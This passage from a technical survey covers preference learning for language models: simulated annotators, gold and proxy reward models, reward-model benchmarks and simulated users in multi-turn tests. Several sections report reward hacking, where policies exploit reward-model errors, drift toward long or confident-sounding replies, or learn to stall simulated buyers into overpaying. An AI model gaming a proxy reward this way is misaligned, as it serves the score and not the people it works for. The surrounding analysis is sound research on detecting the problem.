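Several difficulties of PbRL disappear in this setting. The agent doesn't have to reach distant states, as in RiverSwim, or give up a small reward now for a larger one later. The undetermined constant in the reward, which left success on the EarlyTerm tasks to luck, is harmless here because it doesn't change which reply to a prompt is best. Good results on single replies are therefore no evidence that a method can explore an environment or handle long-run consequences. Some of these difficulties return in conversations of several turns.

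However, the number of possible actions is enormous, and the policy starts out strong. In *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for this setting, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) first trained Meta's LLaMA 7B model on 10,000 example replies. This raised the rate at which people preferred its replies to those of OpenAI's Davinci003 from 7% to 44%. The best preference-learning method then raised the rate to 55%. A simulated robot usually starts from random movements, so its benchmarks test learning a behaviour from scratch, while these test improving one that already works.

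To preserve what the starting model $\pi_0$ can do, many methods penalise the policy for moving away from it:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \eta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures on a logarithmic scale how much more probable the new policy's replies have become on average. The solution multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{\hat r/\eta}$ and rescales the products to sum to 1.

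Suppose the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to write reply A as reply B, but the reward model rates B one point higher. With a penalty strength of $\eta = 0.2$, the odds of B relative to A rise by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, so A remains about seven times as likely. With $\eta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and B becomes 22 times as likely as A. A strong penalty therefore limits both the damage from a mistaken score for an unusual reply and the benefit from a correct one.

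Best-of-$n$ sampling needs no policy training. It draws $n$ replies from the starting model and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.19 for $n = 2$, 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

### Simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm

AlpacaFarm uses language models as annotators, at about a fiftieth of the cost of crowdworkers. Dubois and colleagues first used a single prompt to have GPT-4 choose the better of two replies. Its choices matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker.

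But GPT-4 was too consistent to simulate people. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for GPT-4. They therefore built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from different OpenAI models and prompts, which raised the rate to 0.26. For training labels they also reversed 25% of the choices at random, which raised it to 0.43. If the pool agrees with the human majority 65% of the time, the reversals lower that agreement to about 57%, so the training labels are less accurate and more variable than human labels.

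The added noise changed the conclusions. With human labels, replies improved as the policy earned more predicted reward, then got worse as it exploited errors in the reward model, a problem called over-optimisation. The noisy simulated labels reproduced this decline, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not. A developer using GPT-4 alone would have trained for too long and ranked best-of-1,024 sampling well above PPO, contrary to the human results. Most of the effect may come from the random reversals, since some over-optimisation seemed to appear with them alone, though it was strongest when they were combined with the 13 annotators.

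### How well AlpacaFarm ranked methods

Dubois and colleagues ran the same methods through two pipelines, one in which simulated annotators supplied the training labels and scored the results, and another in which 16 crowdworkers did both. The score is the percentage of 805 instructions on which the judge preferred the model's reply over Davinci003's, with a standard error of just under two percentage points.

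| Method | Simulated pipeline | Human pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| PPO on a reward model | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1,024 sampling | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration (training on best-of-$n$ replies) | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| No preferences, 52,000 example replies | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| No preferences, 10,000 example replies | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME (more training on preferred replies) | 36.6 | 37.9 |

The paper's main result is a rank correlation of 0.98, but that figure includes both an untrained LLaMA and finished models such as GPT-4, which are easy to tell apart. The correlation is 0.94 for the six models in the table. Only four of those six learned from preferences, and both pipelines ranked them in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

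The experiment was also unlikely to reveal a method that the simulator underrated. Two other methods did poorly in simulation, so Dubois and colleagues never tested them with people. They also used the simulator to choose the range of settings for the human runs. So AlpacaFarm's ranking is good evidence that methods that do well in simulation also do well with human labels, but weaker evidence that methods that do poorly in simulation should be dropped.

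The simulator was much worse at producing a usable model. When people judged the finished policies, PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of comparisons, about the same as the model it started from. PPO won 50% when trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% when trained on human labels. The labels that best imitated human inconsistency were the worst for training, so researchers have to choose simulated labels to suit their purpose.

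### When judges share a bias

Simulated annotators and crowdworkers both preferred longer replies. The average reply grew from 278 characters before preference learning to 570 with best-of-16 sampling and 637 with PPO. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, but it capped replies at 300 tokens, so the unit must be characters.)

This preference probably explains why crowdworkers in the human pipeline ranked the small PPO model above ChatGPT. Dubois and colleagues had told ChatGPT to keep its replies under 1,000 characters. Without that limit, on a similar benchmark with a simulated judge, ChatGPT won 89% of its comparisons and the PPO model won 44%.

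High agreement between simulated and human judges cannot reveal such a bias, because both have it. Whether the bias is a flaw depends on what the benchmark is meant to predict. If it is meant to predict users' votes, and users vote for longer replies, a faithful simulator should rate those replies higher too. But if it is meant to predict which replies serve users best, and short answers do, the simulator and the crowdworkers are making the same mistake.

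Another kind of shared bias can arise in the simulated pipeline because the same 13 annotators provide both the labels and the final scores. If they all like confident-sounding answers, the policy learns to sound confident and scores better for it. AlpacaFarm's human pipeline is a check on this, but a researcher who uses only the simulator lacks that check. Dubois and colleagues also assume a judge much more capable than the model in training, and they leave open what happens when one model is both judge and learner. Developers of the most capable models have no judge that meets this assumption.

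### Gold reward models

To study over-optimisation, researchers need a score for the policy at many points during training, and human judgements would be too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a fixed reward model take the place of people:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compares pairs of replies and always prefers the one it scores higher.
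2. These labels train a smaller "proxy" reward model, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling maximises the proxy's score.
4. The gold model scores the resulting replies.

The gold model serves as an oracle teacher and as the ground-truth reward. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score $R$ follows these formulas:

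$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The starting policy scores 0, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two formulas. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The RL formula cannot hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

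The best-of-$n$ formula peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with a score of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The constants $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, chosen here only for illustration, put the peak at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4:

| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

In this example, the reply that the proxy scores highest out of 60,000 is hardly better than the one it scores highest out of 4. The proxy's score keeps rising as the number of replies grows, so someone watching only that score would not notice how little the replies improve.

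Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores before declining. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the best gold score, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

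### Why the score falls

Random errors in the proxy would not be enough to produce a decline. Suppose its score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean 0. Among replies with a proxy score of $\hat x$, the average gold score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, and more optimisation always helps. Gao and colleagues think the decline occurs mainly because optimisation produces replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer replies were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops being useful. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing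 apologies.

This also explains why a test with a gold model can underestimate the problem. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for all their gold and proxy models. If both models overrate long replies, a policy that writes longer ones raises both scores, and the error looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models may limit how well their results apply to real use. They also point out that their setup leaves out differences between human labels and what people really want.

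In one of their published examples, the gold model scored a wrong answer above the right one. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 replies, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 30,000 replies, the proxy scored a description of a pothole highest, and the gold model gave it 0.55.

### Gold-model results since 2022

The method remains in use with larger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from a different model family. They asked how the highest achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons $M$. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved that the gain over the starting policy is at most

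$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Moving further from the starting policy is useful only if there are enough labels to support it.

In their experiments, $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which rises by only 40% over that range, so extra labels soon have little effect. For the smallest proxy, the data could not distinguish this formula from $\ln M$, but both fitted far better than $\sqrt M$ or $M$. The result held when the team added noise that changed a third of the labels. But they increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They also chose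 or reweighted replies from the starting model instead of training a policy.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm as its gold model and proxies with 70 and 160 million parameters. It argues that this difference in size justifies treating the gold model as a substitute for human labellers. The difference does make the gold model hard to imitate, so over-optimisation can appear, but it doesn't show that the gold model's judgements resemble those of people.

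### Over-optimisation with people as judges

AlpacaFarm's human pipeline is direct evidence that the rise and fall also occurs when people supply the labels and judge the results. But it used few models and measurements, so it confirms only the general shape of the curve, not the exact formulas.

Other checks replace the gold model with a different language model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences are the gold standard. Correcting for length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length bias alone does not explain the decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses GPT-4o rather than people as the judge in its "non-synthetic" experiment.

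A small set of human ratings may predict the first part of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start from texts that several people have rated. They then calculate how average human-rated quality changes as texts with high proxy scores gain weight. For a small KL divergence $K$, they derive

$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{K} + BK, \qquad A = \sqrt 2\,\rho\,\sigma_J,$$

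where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings, and $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. This has the same form as the best-of-$n$ formula of Gao and colleagues, with $A = \alpha$ and $B = -\beta$. A correlation of 0.5 gives an initial gain of about 0.22 standard deviations at $K = 0.1$. $B$ depends on how good the texts with unusually high or low proxy scores are, so two judges with the same correlation can produce different curves.

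The team estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the rated texts and predicted the gains on the rest. The predictions were more accurate than those based on $A$ alone for summaries, translations and stories, and also when GPT-4o judged the summaries. But the team tested only divergences up to 0.1, and even choosing the better of two replies has a divergence of 0.19. The method therefore gives little information about where quality begins to fall. When they trained a model with DPO, the gain was about half what they had predicted, and they measured it with a reward model rather than human ratings.

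### Test sets for reward models

Training a policy to evaluate each reward model takes a lot of computation, so developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the reward model scores one good reply and three bad ones, and it is correct if the good one gets the highest score, so guessing is right 25% of the time. Another area uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the reward model doesn't score any right answer much higher than the others.

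Malik and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict useful results. In the first experiment, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 replies from the same language model, on seven benchmarks covering areas such as mathematics, programming and factual questions. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

The second experiment used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Very poor reward models led to worse policies, but reward models with test scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some high-scoring reward models gave little or no improvement. Results were worst when the reward model and the policy were built on different base models, and training the two on mismatched prompts also hurt. A second setting of the KL penalty did not close the gap.

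Picking from 16 replies resembles the test itself, whereas in PPO the policy changes in response to the scores and can move towards replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. The 113 reward models also covered a wide range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model, instead of using the finished reward model. They measured outcomes by performance on benchmarks, so the study doesn't show which policy people would prefer.

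### Human votes after training

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge language models trained with different reward models. They used each of nine reward models popular at the time to choose good and bad replies to 8,000 prompts, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices with DPO. For six days, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, voted on the trained models' replies. The 12,190 votes gave each trained model a score similar to a chess rating, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The table also gives each reward model's accuracy at telling correct replies from incorrect ones.

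| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| *None (the starting model)* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 1172 |

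Four of the nine reward models produced a policy no better than the starting model. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting model, which means that people would prefer it about 55% of the time. InternLM2-20B was more accurate than the smaller InternLM2 model, but the policy it produced scored 31 points lower.

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.6, and it drops to about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B. Accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human votes was a better predictor, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their best measures. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures on the same nine policies, which tends to exaggerate the best result. The test votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so the correlation might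 be lower for users elsewhere.

The original RewardBench did worse. Among these reward models, those that scored higher on it tended to produce policies that scored lower. Frick and colleagues had chosen models that did well on RewardBench, which leaves little variation for it to explain, but a developer choosing between leading reward models faces the same situation.

Human votes partly measure the style of the replies. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, accuracy on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on correctness predicted them as well as before. They also found that a reward model's results in its weakest areas predicted the policy's score better than its average result did. They suggest that training exploits any weak area, which an average can hide.

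### Newer tests of reward models

More recent studies confirm that judges with similar test scores can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, as judges for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. They had similar accuracy on three test sets, and the predicted reward rose steadily during training with both. But the policy kept improving on other benchmarks when trained with Qwen3-14B, and its performance collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

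Researchers have responded with new test sets. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on an existing multilingual test set explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while their accuracy on the paper's own test set explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports that its test set predicts the results of best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO better than other test sets do.

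These claims are hard to compare because each team chose the outcomes that its own test set had to predict. A test of cultural knowledge should predict performance on tasks that need cultural knowledge, and may not predict anything else. The labels raise a similar problem because, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, RLHF treats labellers' judgements in a controlled setting as if they were the wishes of the eventual users. Even if a reward model predicted those labels almost perfectly, training with it could change replies in ways that users do not notice or want.

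## Testing on conversations with simulated users

In a conversation, each of the model's replies influences what the user writes next, so a conversational benchmark, unlike a benchmark of single replies, needs something that responds. This is usually a simulated user, a program that plays the human side. It has the same role as the physics engine in a robot benchmark, but nobody has equations for how people react. An agent trained against a simulated user can also learn its quirks, as the navigation robots learned to slide along simulated walls.

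### How a multi-turn benchmark works

A typical test has three steps:

1. The benchmark draws a goal or persona for the simulated user, such as returning an air purifier. The agent doesn't see it.
2. The agent and the simulated user take turns until one of them ends the conversation or they reach a limit.
3. A program, a language model or a person scores the whole conversation or compares it with another one.

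*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes a conversation with a user as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state is the conversation so far, an action is a complete reply, and the next state adds that reply and the user's response. The learner gets one preference label for each pair of finished conversations.

*A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) describes two ways to build a simulated user. An agenda-based simulator starts with a random goal, keeps a list of the statements and questions it has yet to send, and follows handwritten rules. A data-driven simulator is a neural network trained to produce the user's next message from the conversation so far. Most recent benchmarks use a language model given a written description of the user.

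### When the better reply leads to the worse conversation

Suppose a teaching agent has to explain the periodic table to a student and does not know that the student learns best through discussion. The agent can start with a clear explanation of how the table arranges the elements, or it can ask how the student likes to learn. Judged as a single reply, the explanation is better, because the question teaches no chemistry. But if the agent starts with the explanation, the student gets lost and asks to talk it through, the agent adds more facts, and the student gives up. If the agent starts with the question, the student says that discussions help, the agent asks why helium and neon might share a column, and the student works it out.

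This example is invented, but it resembles two sample conversations from Lang and colleagues. In one, a student who asks for a discussion gets a lecture and leaves. In the other, the teacher agrees to a discussion and the student understands.

Suppose a lesson goes well 30% of the time when it opens with the explanation and 80% of the time when it opens with the question. A judge who compares one finished lesson of each kind, and tosses a coin when they are equally good, will choose the question 75% of the time. A judge who sees only the opening replies might prefer the explanation every time.

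The algorithm of Lang and colleagues, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), uses judgements of whole conversations to value individual replies. Let $Q_t(x,y)$ be the probability that a conversation wins if the agent gives reply $y$ at point $x$ and then follows its current policy $\pi_t$. Its opponent is a new conversation by the same policy, and $Q_t$ also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\mu$. The update is

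$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \mu(y\mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta\, Q_t(x,y)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty and $\eta$ is the step size. If the agent currently opens with the explanation 90% of the time, a lesson that opens with the question wins with probability $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.725$. A lesson that opens with the explanation wins with probability 0.475. Ignoring the penalty, one update with $\eta = 4$ multiplies the odds of asking the question by $e^{4 \times 0.25} \approx 2.7$, which raises its share from 10% to 23%.

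Lang and colleagues prove that MTPO approaches a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time once the penalty is included. Such a policy exists even if preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which no reward model can represent. The proof assumes that the exact value of every reply is known, but the experiments estimate these values with neural networks and omit one term that stabilises the update.

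### Education Dialogue

To test MTPO, Lang and colleagues built Education Dialogue, in which a teacher (the agent) explains a topic to a student (the simulated user). They had Google's Gemini Ultra write complete lessons for students with different habits, such as a student who gets anxious without class discussion, then trained two small T5 language models on these lessons, one as the teacher and one as the student.

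Gemini also provided the preference labels by comparing pairs of lessons, so no person labelled the lessons. Its instructions list qualities such as clear presentation and encouraging questions, "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic". The labels therefore reward lessons that look like good teaching, even if the student learns nothing.

The main baseline treats each turn as a separate problem. Gemini compares two possible replies at the same point by their likely effect on the conversation, and a reward model is trained on these labels. Another method, multi-turn RLHF, fits a reward model to comparisons of whole lessons. For each pair of methods, the table shows how often Gemini preferred the first method's lessons to the second's in 1,000 comparisons. MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO that mixes the current policy with the starting one.

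| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72% | 93% or 95% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

(The published table contains both 93% and 95% for the same comparison, depending on which method comes first.)

Judging whole lessons helped, especially with the larger model, but the advantage of multi-turn RLHF depended on which model it was compared with. With a smaller language model as judge, multi-turn RLHF beat single-turn RLHF 60% of the time. But it beat the starting model 79% of the time, while single-turn RLHF did so 84% of the time. Single-turn RLHF would therefore have ranked higher if the paper had reported only win rates against the starting model.

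Another baseline continued both candidate replies to the end of the lesson before Gemini compared them. It did no better than judging the replies directly, although it should solve the problem in the periodic table example. Lang and colleagues point out that such labels go out of date because they depend on how the old policy would have continued the lesson.

Training and testing used the same student model, and Gemini provided both the labels and the final verdicts. Lang and colleagues state that their goal was to match Gemini's preferences, not people's. The results are good evidence that MTPO can optimise for a judgement of whole conversations, but they don't show that it produces a better teacher.

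### Car Dealer and LMRL-Gym

Lang and colleagues also used Car Dealer, in which the agent tries to sell a car for as much as possible. A language model extracts the final price from the conversation, and a Bradley-Terry teacher compares the prices. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average score of 58.4. MTPO reached 57.1 with labels computed directly from prices and 58.6 with a learned preference model, while multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. The learned preference model only approximates the teacher, so it should not produce better results than the teacher's own labels, and differences of one or two points may come from other details of training.

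Car Dealer comes from Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023), in *LMRL Gym*, a benchmark of eight text tasks with numeric rewards:

- Five tasks test specific abilities without a human partner: Maze, Text-Nav (exploring a house described in words), Wordle, chess and chess endgames.
- Three are dialogues: 20 Questions, Guess My City and Car Dealer.

Abdulhai and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 1,000 conversations for the two guessing games. They trained two small GPT-2 models on these conversations, one for each side, and used the models to generate 100,000 more. One model then served as the simulated user. Abdulhai and colleagues built Car Dealer in a similar way, with three types of buyer and three types of seller.

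The best method Abdulhai and colleagues trained on Guess My City learned to predict future reward from recorded conversations. It scored 88 on a scale where 50 is the average of the recordings and 100 is the maximum. PPO scored 50. GPT-4 scored 92 with only a prompt containing examples and no training on the task. They think this is because GPT-3.5, a related model, generated the simulator's original data. An agent can thus do well because it resembles the simulated user, an advantage it would not have with people.

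The sample conversations also show a weakness in the simulated buyers, which sometimes agree to pay more than their budgets. In one, a trained agent refused every request for a discount and sold a car for $75,000 to a buyer with a budget of $70,000. In another, a buyer with a limit of $10,000 agreed to pay $15,000 after the seller had stated that price five times. A real buyer could leave instead. An agent rewarded for the sale price may therefore learn to be stubborn, and its score would rise as it did.

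The only test involving people was a survey in which 16 participants rated how natural 18 conversations seemed. They rated 56% of the conversations written by GPT and 59% of those from a trained agent as at least neutral, a difference that was not significant. Nobody tested whether the trained agents could sell cars to people or guess their home towns. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the benchmark is meant to test algorithms, not skill at talking to humans.

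### A comparison of six simulators

Naturalness was a poor guide to how useful a simulated user was for training in an earlier experiment that tested the trained agents with people. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, built six simulated users for finding and booking restaurants. Three followed a handwritten agenda and three learned from recorded conversations. Each produced sentences from templates, by retrieving real users' sentences, or with a neural network.

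The researchers trained one agent on each simulator with numeric rewards, then had 100 crowdworkers talk to each agent. Each worker then said whether the agent had solved their problem, and an answer of "partially" counted as half. Ten volunteers also read simulated conversations and rated each simulator's overall quality.

| Simulator used for training | Success with that simulator | Average success with all six | Problems solved for people | Rating of the simulator |
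|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 4.50 |
| Agenda, retrieval | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% | 3.74 |
| Agenda, neural network | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% | 3.36 |
| Learned, templates | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% | 4.74 |
| Learned, retrieval | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% | 4.01 |
| Learned, neural network | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% | 2.64 |

Success with the training simulator was almost useless for ranking the agents. It put 8 of the 15 pairs in the same order as the human results, about as many as guessing would, and five of those eight involve the last agent, which was clearly the worst. Average success with all six simulators matched the human order for 13 pairs, and a random ranking would do that well only about 3% of the time. The human figures have margins of error of 5 to 7 points, so the order of some pairs is uncertain.

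Excluding the last row, simulators with higher ratings tended to produce worse agents. The volunteers liked the learned simulator with templates best, but the agent trained with it solved fewer problems than the other four agents. Shi and colleagues found that the learned simulators seldom departed from the most common paths through a conversation, so their agents had little practice with less common requests. Someone reading a few fluent conversations would not notice that those requests were missing.

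### Real and simulated customers

Two studies from 2026 compare language models with people in the role of the user on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The user is given a task, such as exchanging a suitcase for a red one, and the agent has to follow the company's policies and update its database. A program checks the database at the end. These studies evaluate existing agents and involve no preference learning, but the user has the same role as in preference learning.

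In the larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people in the United States and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. Three people did each task, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models gave a higher success rate than people did. Four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation gave a lower rate, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions.

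People's messages were shorter and less polite than those of a typical simulator:

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggesting a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to put more information in each message. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, gave an average of 4.8 identifiers per message, such as order numbers or email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed little more than a name and postcode when asked for details, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and finished in three. When the agent looked up the wrong flight booking, a person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested an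 alternative. Zhou and colleagues counted such behaviour by matching words, which is approximate, and chose the examples to illustrate the pattern.

Real customers may be even less cooperative than these participants, who were paid to play a role. A GPT-5 judge also removed conversations in which participants did not follow their instructions well enough.

Asking the simulator to behave more like a person did not help overall. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The simulator's success rates also became a worse guide to the human ones.

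### Similar behaviour and similar results

To compare success rates, Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between simulated and human results:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b w_b\, \big|\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{human}}(b)\big|.$$

Here $\hat p(b)$ is the agent's success rate in difficulty group $b$, and $w_b$ is the share of tasks in that group. Comparing different groups of people in this way gave an error of 8.1 percentage points. GPT-4o had the lowest error of the 16 simulators in the paper's main table, at 9.6 points, although it ranked only 13th for writing in a human style. GPT-5.1's reactions to problems were the most like people's, but its error was 17.2 points. A simulator can therefore resemble people and still predict results badly, as in the robot navigation experiment. Differences of a point or two between simulators are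 too small to distinguish from noise.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the other study, found a calibration error of 15.1 points for people in the United States. The agent and the simulated user were both GPT-4o. The team ran each retail task five times in simulation and chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes. This made the simulated success rate 50% by design, and the human rate was 45.2%. The two rates are close because larger differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where every simulated run had failed, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where three of the five had succeeded.

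Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the tasks were selected. A task can fail five times by bad luck, and it would then do better in new simulated runs too. If all underlying success rates were equally common, a task with no successes in five runs would succeed in about 14% of further runs. A task with three successes would succeed in about 57%, close to its original three in five, so luck explains little of the shortfall there. But each group contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could change its result a great deal.

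The simulated user also matched some groups of people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people per group, who each did four tasks. White speakers of Standard American English had a success rate of 50.6% and a calibration error of 11.7 points, compared with 39.4% and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, but one of those groups had only 22 members. Differences between young adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were not statistically significant.

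The choice of simulator affects the agent's score. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the user and 75.9% of the time when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulator between two tests could mistake the higher score for an improvement in the agent.

Each study tested people with only one agent, so neither can show whether simulated users rank agents correctly. An error that raises every agent's success rate by ten points would not affect the ranking, but one that favours agents which never ask for missing information would. No one had trained the agents against these simulators either, and such training could let them exploit differences between simulated users and people.

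### Scores and labels from simulated users

A simulated user can also judge the conversation. In a survey after each task, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale than people did. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task success. Generous ratings are less of a problem when learning from preferences, because adding the same amount to two conversations' ratings does not change which one is rated higher. The study does not report how often the model and people would prefer the same conversation.

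People also disagreed with τ-bench's own reward, judging the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that its program had marked as failures. Some people may have missed a mistake in the database, and the program may have rejected acceptable solutions, since later audits found faults in the benchmark. Either way, an agent trained on this reward would learn a goal that differs from customer satisfaction.

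### Why researchers still use simulated users

Learning only from conversations with people would take too long. Seshadri and colleagues expected four conversations to take 35 to 40 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 training conversations would take roughly 1,500 to 1,700 hours, and comparing several methods would multiply that time. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) notes that an algorithm can interact with a simulated user at almost no cost, but calls the gap between simulators and people the major limitation of this approach.

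Simulated users also make experiments easier to repeat. Two teams can test their agents with the same goals and the same simulator, whereas a new group of people would have different habits and moods. Simulation also protects real customers from an agent that learns to insult them or cancel the wrong orders during training. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) therefore recommends starting with simulated training, after which the agent can continue learning from people.

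These advantages matter most for finding errors in an algorithm and discarding versions that clearly fail. They also make it practical to test each agent on several different simulators. In the restaurant experiment, this predicted human results much better than testing on a single simulator.

### What a validated simulator would have to show

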